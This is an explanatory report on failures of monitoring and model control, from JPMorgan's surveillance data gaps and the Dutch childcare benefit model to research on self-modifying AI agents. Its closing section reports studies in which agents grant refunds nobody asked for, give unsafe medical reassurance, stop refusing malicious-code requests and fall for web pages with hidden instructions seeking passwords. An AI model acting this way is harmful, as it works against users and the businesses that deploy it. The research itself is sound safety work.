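Unlike Meta, whose data spread too far, JPMorgan failed to get some trading data to the software that monitors it. The software checks the bank's and its clients' trading for signs of misconduct such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders he means to cancel, to mislead others about demand. From 2014 to 2021 it failed to receive billions of order messages (instructions to place, change or cancel an order) from a single US exchange. It missed more than 99 per cent of the messages there, according to *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2024) by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

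Most of these messages came from three algorithmic trading firms with sponsored access, an arrangement in which clients send orders to an exchange under a bank's membership. Such firms place and cancel orders very quickly, so JPMorgan probably missed a smaller share of completed trades than of messages. That does little to help detect spoofing, because the evidence is in the cancelled orders.

Monitoring software raises no alerts when it receives no data, so an empty feed can look the same as honest trading. In September 2020 JPMorgan settled charges of spoofing and told the CFTC that its systems now watched trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. The bank maintains that it did not yet know about gaps in the data those systems received. The number of exchanges could not have revealed the gaps, because it does not show how much of each exchange's data the software receives. Like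 the court that oversaw the NSA's alert list, the CFTC was given a description that the operator had not checked against the system.

JPMorgan found the problem in June 2021, while it was connecting a new exchange. A worldwide review then revealed gaps of varying sizes on at least 30 trading venues. Staff had not set up some data feeds to deliver complete records. The bank checked for missing data every quarter, but it had exempted feeds that came directly from exchanges because it assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" whose data needed no testing. The exchanges' records may well have been perfect, but the bank failed to get all of them into its surveillance software.

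### Comparing what arrived with what should have arrived

JPMorgan skipped a check called reconciliation, which compares the records received with the records expected. Suppose a smaller bank trades on three exchanges, and each exchange sends a statement at the end of the day with the number of messages it handled for the bank. The bank compares these figures with the number of messages in its monitoring system.

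| Exchange | Messages expected | Messages received | Share missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900,000 | 900,000 | 0% |
| B | 90,000 | 89,100 | 1% |
| C | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 989,200 | 1.1% |

The bank is watching almost nothing on exchange C, so a trader who wanted to avoid notice could trade there. A manager who saw only the bottom row might miss this, because the system received nearly 99 per cent of all messages. The bank therefore has to compare the figures for each exchange separately, and perhaps for each client as well.

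The expected figure has to come from outside the feed that the bank is testing. If the bank instead counted messages as they entered the monitoring system and again after processing, exchange C would show 100 both times and pass. A careful check also compares the messages' identifiers, because a feed that loses 500 messages and delivers another 500 twice will still have the right total. If the bank trades on an exchange D that nobody has put on the list, the table will have no row for it, which is one reason to keep a complete register of systems and venues.

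If the bank makes this comparison quarterly, a new gap can stay open for three months, while a daily check should catch it by the next morning. Even a quarterly check would have found JPMorgan's gap years earlier if it had included the feeds from the exchanges.

The *Consent Order* from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, required JPMorgan to automate these comparisons where it could and to keep an accurate and complete inventory of trading venues. JPMorgan also had to assess how changing one system might affect those upstream and downstream, which is hard to do without a map of data lineage. Until the OCC was satisfied, the bank needed the regulator's agreement to start trading on any new venue.

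The OCC (2024) fined JPMorgan $250 million, and the Federal Reserve (2024) fined it about $98.2 million. The CFTC set its penalty at $200 million but let the other two fines count toward half of it, so JPMorgan owed about $448 million in all. JPMorgan admitted the CFTC's account of the gaps and their causes, but neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings.

It is less clear whether the gaps hid any misconduct. In a February 2024 filing quoted by Banking Dive, JPMorgan said its review of the missing data was nearly complete and had found no employee misconduct or harm to clients or the market. The bank was reviewing itself, and in May the CFTC ordered it to finish the review, report the results and hire an independent consultant to examine its surveillance. The OCC ended its own order on 30 March 2026 without a detailed explanation. According to OCC (2026), the agency ends an order when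 a bank has fully complied, but also when the remaining requirements are outdated or form part of a new order. The decision alone therefore does not prove that JPMorgan completed every repair, though the bank told the CFTC that it had closed all the gaps by 2023.

### How well large banks know their own data

Large banks also have trouble assembling the data they use to measure their own risks. The financial crisis that began in 2007 revealed that their computer systems were inadequate for this, and in 2013 the Basel Committee published principles for collecting and reporting such data, known as BCBS 239. There are 11 principles for banks, which had three years to comply, and three for their supervisors (Kutler, 2026, *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*).

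The latest official ratings are in the Basel Committee's November 2023 report, which uses data from June 2022. Supervisors scored 31 of the world's largest banks, including JPMorgan, from 1 to 4 on each principle. Only two banks complied fully with every principle, and no principle had full compliance from all 31 banks. Most banks scored 3 or 4, and a 3 means only minor work remains. But Kutler cites an analysis by the accounting firm PwC in which the average score rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. The average fell for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports. The Basel Committee cautions that some of the changes may reflect closer inspection by supervisors.

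Banks tended to rate themselves more highly than their supervisors did. Some considered themselves fully compliant while they were still partway through repairs to their data that would take several years. Many of these banks had interpreted the principles as covering only some of their data problems. By 2024, banks in the euro area rated themselves more modestly. The ECB asked 105 of them to assess themselves, and overall they did not think they fully met its expectations.

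Several of the 31 banks lacked complete data lineage, which made faulty data harder to detect. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a January newsletter with no new ratings, still lists lineage among the difficulties. Old systems and scattered data make it hard to trace a figure from end to end, and the lineage map needs continual updating as the bank changes.

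The association of German private banks, Bankenverband (2026), argues in a position paper that supervisors should let banks trace data in stages and according to risk, because not all data needs equally fine lineage or equally strict controls. This is sensible, since a bank that tried to map every column of every table might never finish, but it is difficult to decide what to leave out. JPMorgan made a similar judgement about risk when it exempted the exchange feeds from its quarterly check, and it chose the wrong feeds. A bank that wants to trace some data less closely could still count the records at both ends, which takes much less work than mapping everything in between.

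The Basel Committee found in 2023 that supervisors mostly relied on follow-up letters and independent reviews, and very rarely used harsher measures such as limits on a bank's business or payments to its shareholders. In November 2026 the ECB reported that poor data quality, weak IT architecture and too much manual work were still hindering risk management at large banks, according to Bentzien in *EZB*. The ECB now expects banks to correct their risk data by agreed deadlines and will take enforcement action if they do not, as ABC Color's *El BCE advierte a bancos que el impacto de los conflictos tardará* (2026) reports.

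## Models that change as they are retrained

A bank's model can end up behaving differently from the one its managers approved, even if the bank can trace all its data and receives every record it needs. Organisations retrain models because fraudsters, borrowers and markets change. Each retraining produces a new model, which may lead the organisation to block or investigate different people, although nobody chose that result. Toye Scott and colleagues divide a model's life into data, design, implementation and performance, and treat regular recalibration as part of the last stage. In practice, recalibration repeats much of the earlier work, often with less scrutiny than the first time.

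### Once round the cycle

Suppose the imaginary bank retrains its fraud model every month on recent payments, each marked as fraudulent or legitimate. Analysts mark the payments that the model blocked, but for the rest the bank relies on customers to report fraud. Some customers don't read their statements for weeks, so a recent fraud may still be marked as legitimate when the retraining starts. If an engineer moves the retraining two weeks earlier, probably thinking of this as a change to the timetable, more of these frauds will carry the wrong mark, and the new model will be less likely to block the newest kinds of fraud.

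Software then refits the model by searching for the weights that best reproduce the marks. If the analysts were short of time in December and released every blocked payment under £20 without looking at it, the new model learns to treat small payments as honest and stops blocking them. The bank now lets small frauds through, although no manager decided that it should.

Engineers then test the new version on payments they kept out of the training data. The old version blocked 700 honest payments a day and the new one blocks 600, so they recommend it. But among customers under 25, the number has risen from 50 to 150, and nobody will notice unless the test report gives figures by age. The test can't reveal the problem with small payments, because it also relies on the analysts' marks and so counts a model as correct when it ignores small frauds.

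After the new version is released, the bank still blocks the 1,000 highest-scoring payments each day, and the fraud managers' chart looks normal. But the call centre uses the same scores, and phones every customer whose payment scores above 0.8. Retraining has changed the scale, so the number of payments above 0.8 has risen from 200 a day to 2,000. The new version also determines which payments the analysts see, and their verdicts go into next month's data.

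### Checks that justify themselves

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that affect what they predict, uses the term "model feedback loop" for cases where a model's training or validation data depend on decisions based on its earlier predictions. For example, a bank sees whether the people it lends to repay, but never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

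A small benefits office shows how such a loop works. It can make 100 checks a year on two groups of 1,000 people, and the true fraud rate is 5 per cent in both. For a reason nobody remembers, it makes 80 checks in group A and 20 in group B. On average, inspectors find 4 cases in group A and 1 in group B. Since four-fifths of the known fraud is in group A, the office seems justified in making 80 checks there again next year. Any other split would have seemed just as justified, because if the office had started with 30 checks in group A, it would have found 30 per cent of its cases there on average.

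The office could discover its mistake by dividing the frauds it found by the checks it made, since 4 out of 80 in group A and 1 out of 20 in group B are both 5 per cent. A model makes the same mistake if engineers mark everyone who wasn't checked as honest. It then learns from 4 frauds among 1,000 people in group A and 1 among 1,000 in group B, so group A looks four times as risky. If the engineers leave the unchecked people out of the training data, the two groups look equally risky.

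The imbalance can also grow. Suppose the office moves ten checks each year to the group with more known fraud. Group A gets 90 checks the next year and 100 the year after. Group B then gets none, so fraud there could double without appearing in the data.

Random checks are the usual remedy, but many are needed. With only 20 checks in group B, there is a 36 per cent chance that inspectors will find no fraud there in a given year. A much larger office with 10,000 checks might choose 2,000 at random, about 1,000 in each group, and expect to find some 50 cases in each. That is enough to notice if the rate in one group has doubled. Random checks also put honest people through investigations that the office has no particular reason to conduct.

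Feedback does not always make a bias worse. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used real crime data from Baltimore to simulate three systems that direct police to places where crime is predicted. Bias grew in most scenarios. In the exceptions, the pattern of reported and newly discovered crime changed, which shifted police attention to other neighbourhoods, and by the end a different racial group was receiving the most attention. The researchers chose not to run the simulation for longer because the underlying pattern of crime would also have shifted, and they could not have attributed the results to a single cause. Managers of a real system also have difficulty isolating a single cause, and they cannot run the system again under different conditions.

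A feedback loop can even make a model look better. The thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses a speech recognition system that ends up receiving data only from native speakers and may then adapt even more closely to them. If other speakers have stopped using the system, its average accuracy will probably rise and complaints will fall.

### The population stability index

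Managers want to detect drift before it does damage, but outcomes take time to arrive. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted 12-month default risk of 5 per cent. The lender has to wait the full 12 months to see whether about five default. In the meantime, lenders check whether their present customers still resemble those used to build the model. The population stability index has become something of an industry standard for this check.

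To calculate it, the lender divides customers into bands by score. The expected share of a band is the proportion of customers who were in it when the lender built the model, and the actual share is the proportion in it now. The index is then

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share),

where Σ means that the lender adds up the results for all the bands, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a band has grown, both factors are positive. If it has shrunk, both are negative and their product is again positive. Changes in different bands therefore cannot cancel each other out.

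| Risk band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | | | 0.241 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little has changed, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 means the lender should investigate, and a higher value means the lender should consider rebuilding the model. Some lenders set the upper limit at 0.2. In the table, the share of customers in the high-risk band has doubled, yet the index is 0.24, just under the more common limit of 0.25. The index also depends on the choice of bands. If the lender had merged the low and middle bands, the index for the same customers would have been 0.20.

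Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically. The obvious alternative, testing whether a change is larger than chance would produce, works badly with very large samples. Among a million customers, a rise in one band's share from 50 to 50.2 per cent would easily be statistically significant but would hardly matter to the lender.

Frequent retraining creates a further problem if the lender also updates the expected shares each time. Suppose the shares in the table shift in ten equal monthly steps. Each month's index, measured against the month before, stays below 0.003, so no alarm goes off even though the total change reaches 0.24. The lender can avoid this by also comparing each month's shares with the original ones.

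The index also can't detect a change in what the scores mean, because the formula contains no outcomes. Suppose the three bands keep their shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but a recession doubles the rate of default in the high-risk band from 10 to 20 per cent. The index is still zero. Similarly, the imaginary bank's drift didn't show in its chart of blocked payments. To notice such a change, managers need to track outcomes in each band, even if those outcomes arrive late.

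The index can also rise when customers are as likely to repay as before. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats customers with more than two recent credit enquiries as high-risk. If a new lender enters the market and looks up everyone's credit record to plan its advertising, every potential customer gains an enquiry and their scores worsen. Somebody would then have to find out why the index had risen before deciding whether to change the model.

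### The Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a model that officials retrained for years, partly on cases the model itself had selected. The benefits office of the Dutch Tax Administration wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made some of them repay thousands of euros. State secretary Van Huffelen described the model to parliament in a letter (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021).

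From April 2013 to November 2019, the office used the model to choose which applications for rent and childcare benefits, and which changes to them, to check. Every month the model gave each draft decision a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that the application contained errors. The average score was 0.05, and over 90 per cent scored below 0.2. Caseworkers then checked as many of the highest-scoring cases by hand as staffing allowed.

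Officials trained the first version on applications that staff had already judged correct or incorrect. Later they added applications that the model had selected and others chosen at random. Each update changed the weights of the risk indicators, and some indicators were dropped because they no longer helped to predict errors. The random cases should have weakened any feedback loop, but Van Huffelen did not say how many there were.

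Nobody told the caseworkers why the model had selected an application or what score it had given. There is a reason to withhold the score, since a reviewer who sees 0.95 may go looking for a mistake. But caseworkers who don't know why an application was selected can't notice that the reason is a bad one or explain it to the applicant. Their verdicts were also not always reliable. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the office wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send in documents or when the office failed to record them properly. If officials then used such a case as an example of an incorrect application, they would have trained the model on the office's own mistake.

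One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that self-learning without meaningful human oversight produced a "discriminatory loop", in which the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. According to the ministry, the indicator's influence instead shrank as the model received more examples of correct applications from non-Dutch parents. The office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

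Retraining seems to have weakened the explicit use of nationality, but that does not show that the model as a whole became fairer. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that an apparently neutral feature, such as a postcode, can act as a proxy for nationality or ethnicity. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applications, people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented, as were single parents, city dwellers and families with incomes below €20,000. Van Huffelen attributed part of this to the benefits themselves, because people with low incomes receive the largest amounts, but accepted that she could not rule out bias.

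The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to reconstruct the model's history for its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. It obtained eight scorecards, which list the indicators and their scores, from March 2016 to April 2019. The office had not documented any training before March 2016, so the authority could not confirm for itself whether the model had used nationality in its first three years, although the Tax Administration said that it had.

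As at the NSA, the overseer received a wrong description. In July 2017 the Tax Administration told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra supervision. In April 2019 the benefits office's director conceded that this answer had not been entirely complete. A current scorecard would have shown in 2017 whether nationality was used.

The office evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the financial results. But according to the Ministerie van Financiën, it did not sufficiently consider the model's purpose and its output as a whole. It began to do this in 2018 but did not really do it until the end of 2019, when an advisory committee was investigating the scandal. A monthly table of who was in the top 1,000 might have led the office to do so years earlier.

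### What the law and the fraud drive did

The model was only one cause of the harm. The office used it to choose whom to check and delayed payment to those people, sometimes for months. But under the law, a small mistake could greatly reduce a family's entitlement, and the office applied the law strictly. A parent chosen at random could have faced the same demand for repayment. A milder law would have reduced the hardship even with a biased model in place, while removing the model would have spread it over different families.

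According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, political choices had also led the office to focus on fighting fraud from 2011. This focus intensified after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. Staff who investigated organised fraud then used nationality in ways unrelated to the self-learning model. In July 2013, for instance, an official requested monthly figures on applicants' nationalities to look for unusual increases. The authority found that using nationality was unlawful and discriminatory both in the model and in these investigations.

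Responsibility for the nationality indicator is harder to assign. Officials made a policy decision to include it in the model, partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because they had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. But managers let the software set the indicator's weight during retraining, and therefore its effect in any particular month.

In 2021 the office was testing a replacement model on 500 rent benefit applications. The new model did not learn its weights from past cases, and officials had decided not to reuse the old examples. Caseworkers would know why an application had been selected and would tell the applicant. This approach gives up whatever accuracy retraining might have added, but the model changes only when managers decide to change it.

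### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

An organisation that tests every model before release may still not know what is running afterwards. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission took action against Two Sigma, an investment firm that uses computer models to trade. Employees had recognised weaknesses in some of these models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. It also failed to supervise an employee whose unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models affected its investment decisions for clients. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and had already voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts.

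Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* reports that, according to the SEC, many employees had unrestricted access to a database of parameters for some of Two Sigma's trading models. Parameters are the numbers that determine how a model's code turns data into a forecast. So an employee could change a model's behaviour without touching the code the firm had approved.

In September 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors brought charges against the employee, Jian Wu. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he secretly manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He had allegedly told the firm that these models produced unique forecasts, but his changes made them effectively copy those of its other models. As a result, Two Sigma bought and sold securities in amounts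 it had not intended. Prosecutors say he did this to inflate his pay, which was $23 million for 2022.

In a 2023 court filing, before the charges, Wu denied responsibility for the losses. He blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. Both his account and the SEC's describe a firm in which approving a model did not prevent later changes to it. The alleged changes began more than two and a half years after employees had recognised the weaknesses.

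A person altered these models on purpose, whereas drift comes from routine retraining. But retraining changes parameters too, so some of the same controls work for both. A firm can store a digital fingerprint of the approved parameters, a short code that changes if any of them does, and compare it daily with the fingerprint of the parameters in use. The firm could also have measured how closely the supposedly unique forecasts followed those of its other models. That check might have worked even if someone had tampered with the fingerprints.

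### How banks control their models

Banks have the most developed rules for this kind of problem. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance known as SR 11-7, and the OCC issued a matching bulletin. Toye Scott and colleagues explain that both documents covered any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or similar theories to turn data into estimates. The approach, called model risk management, relies largely on four measures.

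In independent validation, people who did not build a model examine its design, data and results, normally before its first use. They need the expertise to find faults and enough authority to get them fixed. At the imaginary bank, a validator might have asked how analysts reached their verdicts on small payments, which the engineers assumed were correct when they tested the model.

A challenger model is a second model that scores the same cases but doesn't decide them. Suppose the bank's current model and its challenger each pick out 1,000 payments a day, and they agree on 800. Of the 200 that only the current model picks, analysts find that 20 are fraudulent. The 200 that only the challenger picks go through, and customers later report 60 of them as fraud. The true number can only be higher, because some customers don't notice. The current model has therefore probably fallen behind. But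 if both models learned from the same hurried verdicts in December, both would ignore small frauds, so their agreement would be little evidence that a small payment is legitimate.

Limits on use restrict a model to the purpose validators examined it for. For example, the bank's validators may have approved the model's scores for ranking payments without considering a call centre that phones everyone with a score above 0.8. If the call centre's use of the scores had needed separate approval, engineers would have known to check the effect on the call centre before each release.

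SR 11-7 called for periodic review of each model, at least once a year, which suits a model that changes rarely. A bank that retrains its model every night could run 365 versions between two reviews. Its validators could instead approve the retraining procedure and limits on what each new version may do. For example, the software might release a new version automatically only if, in every customer group, it blocks at most 10 per cent more honest payments than the last version a person approved. Otherwise the old version would keep running until someone had looked at the new one.

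### The US rules in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance keeps validation, monitoring, comparison with other models and limits on use, but how often a model is reviewed now depends on the model, including how often and how much it changes. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

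The definition of a model is also narrower. It covers only complex quantitative methods and leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. The guidance would probably not apply to yes-or-no tests like those in Michigan's MiDAS, even if a bank used them to accuse customers of fraud.

The guidance does not cover generative AI or agents, which the regulators called "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should choose suitable controls for these systems through their ordinary risk management. The guidance does apply to other AI models, so it covers a fraud model that a bank retrains every night. The three agencies also planned to request information about how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

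Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that in October US regulators were asking banks what limits they place on agents, how they monitor them and how they can shut them down. On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", its term for AI that includes everyday uses such as fraud detection and customer service (OCC, 2026). National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the framework covers generative AI and agents, and that examiners may look at whether a bank can suspend a system, reverse harmful actions and reconstruct what happened.

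The framework creates no new requirements, however. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework's language is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The framework is addressed only to the OCC's own examiners, so it does not directly apply to banks the OCC does not supervise.

The division between the two documents is awkward for a bank that lets an agent retrain its fraud model. If the agent selects the data, refits the model and recommends a release, the April guidance covers the model but not the agent. A validator could then approve the new weights without asking how the agent chose the training examples.

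## Software that rewrites its own instructions, tools or code

When a bank retrains a fraud model, only the weights change, so its validators know what to check. A self-modifying agent can change several parts of itself during ordinary work, and many of these changes look like routine record-keeping. For example, saving a two-line note about a customer may change the agent's later behaviour as much as an engineer's edit to its code would.

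### What an agent can change

A language model retains nothing from one task to the next unless someone retrains it. The software around it stores files and adds some of them to the text the model reads at the start of a later task. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into its model, memory, tools and workflow. Written instructions are worth listing separately from memory, because the model usually reads its instructions every time but sees a memory only when the software retrieves it.

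| Part | What the agent changes | How the change reaches later tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Trains its model on tasks or examples it produced | The new weights process every later task |
| Memory | Saves notes or records of past cases | Software retrieves the notes that most resemble the new task |
| Written instructions | Edits the file that sets out its role and rules | The model reads the file at the start of each task |
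| Tools and skills | Writes or downloads a program, or saves a procedure | The agent uses it whenever a task seems to call for it |
| Workflow | Changes the order of steps, or which agent does which step | Later tasks follow the new steps |

Shao and colleagues write one round of change as θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), where θ is all the parts together, τ is the record of what the agent did, r is the feedback it received, and f is the procedure that turns these into an update. The next task starts from θ′, so a change in round 5 affects what the agent does, and therefore what it can learn, in round 6.

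The feedback often measures only whether the task succeeded or the user was pleased. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, points out that success is evidence that a change was useful in one case, but does not give the agent permission to apply it more widely.

### A lesson about refunds

The imaginary bank has an agent that answers questions about fees. On 3 March a customer asks for a £35 late-payment fee back because she was in hospital. The bank's rules allow this, so the agent refunds the fee, and she gives the agent five stars. The agent then saves a lesson: "Refunding the fee resolves the complaint and earns a high rating." The lesson is true of her case but leaves out that she was in hospital.

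For three weeks the note has no effect, because no new case is similar enough for the software to retrieve it. On 24 March another customer asks what a late-payment fee is. The software retrieves the note, and the agent offers him a refund he hasn't asked for. He also gives five stars, and the agent saves a second note. Each such note makes the software more likely to retrieve one the next time a customer asks about fees. In April the agent writes a tool that refunds a fee in one step, and adds a line to its instruction file so that it will offer refunds early.

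The bank gets 400 of these questions a week. In February the agent refunded 20 fees a week, which cost £700. By 12 May it is refunding 240 a week, which costs £8,400. A manager notices, checks the log of model versions and finds only a routine retraining on 1 May, which used April's conversations. She may well blame the retraining, although the trouble began two months earlier.

Shao and colleagues saw something similar in a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service. The agent used the model Qwen2.5-72B, and every ten rounds they gave it the same kind of check, with ten test questions. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This was one model in one setting, but it suggests that a single rewarded mistake can be enough to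 make an agent less safe.

They also tested seven models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each agent received memories of past cases with their ratings, and then a new request. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro repeated what had earned high ratings, against the interests of the user or the business. No model did so without the memories. In one medical case, Gemini-2.5-Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the result shows that models follow misleading memories, but not how often agents would form them.

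### Before and after self-modification

Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for cases where a system's changes to itself lead to unintended harm. They tested several published systems before and after the systems modified themselves.

| Part changed | System and model | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
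| Weights | SEAgent, UI-TARS-7B-DPO | Unsafe completions of computer tasks | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

In Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding tasks and learns from solving them. After this training, it almost stopped refusing requests for malicious code. Safety can fall in this way even when the self-made training data contain nothing explicitly harmful. On a broader test of harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell less, by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points across four Absolute-Zero models.

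SEAgent operates a computer and trains itself on increasingly difficult tasks built around its recent failures. Greater skill might explain part of the rise from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent, because an agent that gets better at using a computer will probably complete more tasks of every kind, including unsafe ones. But skill cannot easily explain why SEAgent refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before the training, then followed the instructions and clicked on the sites afterwards. The change was also uneven, with unsafe completions falling from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent in tasks involving the puzzles that websites use to keep software out.

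SE-Agent, a different system despite its name, writes code and summarises strategies from its past attempts. It refused 159 of 160 requests for malicious code at first, but only 87 after three rounds of ordinary software repairs. It did not succeed at every request it attempted, but the number of successful attacks rose from 1 to 33.

AFlow searches for the sequence of steps that scores best on coding problems. It selected a workflow that produced three answers and then chose among them. The choosing step tended to pick detailed answers, and in one case it picked code that communicated with an attacker's server instead of code that only printed a message. A manager reading a diagram of the new workflow would have seen no sign of this risk.

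Tools carry a different risk, because a program that is safe for one job may not be safe for the next. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task might be to unpack an archive, for which the agent could write a tool, and the second might involve an archive with a file path designed to reach outside the intended folder. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in the second task an average of 65.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was worst at 76 per cent. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can reveal who a patient is.

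Agents did even worse with downloaded tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the copies into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28 per cent of the 371 samples. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the figures are better evidence of how the failures arise than of how common they are now.

### Lessons from harmless tasks

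An agent's memories may reduce its safety even when they all come from harmless tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this in April with seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Agents did ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated household and saved what they had learned. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks and let them consult these memories, without changing the models' weights.

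Every model became less safe on all three tests. On BrowserART, which tests harmful requests to agents that use a web browser, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across the models, the increases ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, from about 2 to 7 on a second web test, and from about 3 to 12 on the household test.

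In another version of the experiment, agents kept adding memories as they worked, and the researchers measured household safety every 20 steps. The attack success rate rose quickly and then stayed high. No model returned to its starting level, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps. Managers therefore can't assume an agent will correct itself as it gains experience.

Long inputs can make models behave worse regardless of content, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with an equal length of extra detail in the instructions. Attacks on GPT-4o in BrowserART then succeeded 38 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent with its memories. The other four models also stayed within 3 points of their starting rates on that test. This is good evidence that the content of the memories made the models behave worse.

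The likely reason is that a record of completed tasks contains many examples of carrying out a task and none of declining one. The researchers found that most cases that turned from safe to unsafe involved memories of how to carry out a procedure. In some others, including 39 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's household cases, the memory had only helped the agent to write its output in the right format. The agent had previously been safe in these cases because of formatting errors rather than caution, so the figures somewhat overstate how much caution the agents lost.

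Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer again, but it also led them to refuse harmless requests. At the bank, such an agent might turn down the customer who had been in hospital.

### Agents that became harder to trick

An agent can modify itself without becoming less safe. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes agents that spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal agents that keeps each agent's core instructions in a "SOUL" file the agent can edit.

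The researchers then tried to trick agents with 30 web pages that contained hidden or misleading instructions, such as requests to hand over passwords or security keys. With the edited file, the share of successful attacks fell for all four models.

| Model | Successes out of 30 before | Successes out of 30 after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 11 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 4 |
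| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 10 |

Two of these improvements were a difference of only one attack each, which could easily be chance. All four models used the same file, which an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 had edited, so three of them were using another agent's changes. The agents had also stored information in other places, including log files and Python code, but the researchers tested only the SOUL file.

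A plausible explanation is that 34 of the forum's 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness, so agents looking for lessons found plenty of advice to be suspicious. Agents on a forum full of sales tips might have learned different lessons. The two results are compatible because this test measured resistance to trickery, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured whether agents would carry out harmful requests.

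In other experiments in the same report, self-modification did increase risk. Liu and colleagues gave 11 newer models the kind of memory test that Shao and colleagues had used. In customer service, the unsafe rate rose from 10 per cent or less to 90 per cent or more for ten of them. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe answer in any of the four fields. But it had become less safe in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, so a good result on one memory test does not guarantee a good result on another.

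### The ratchet argument

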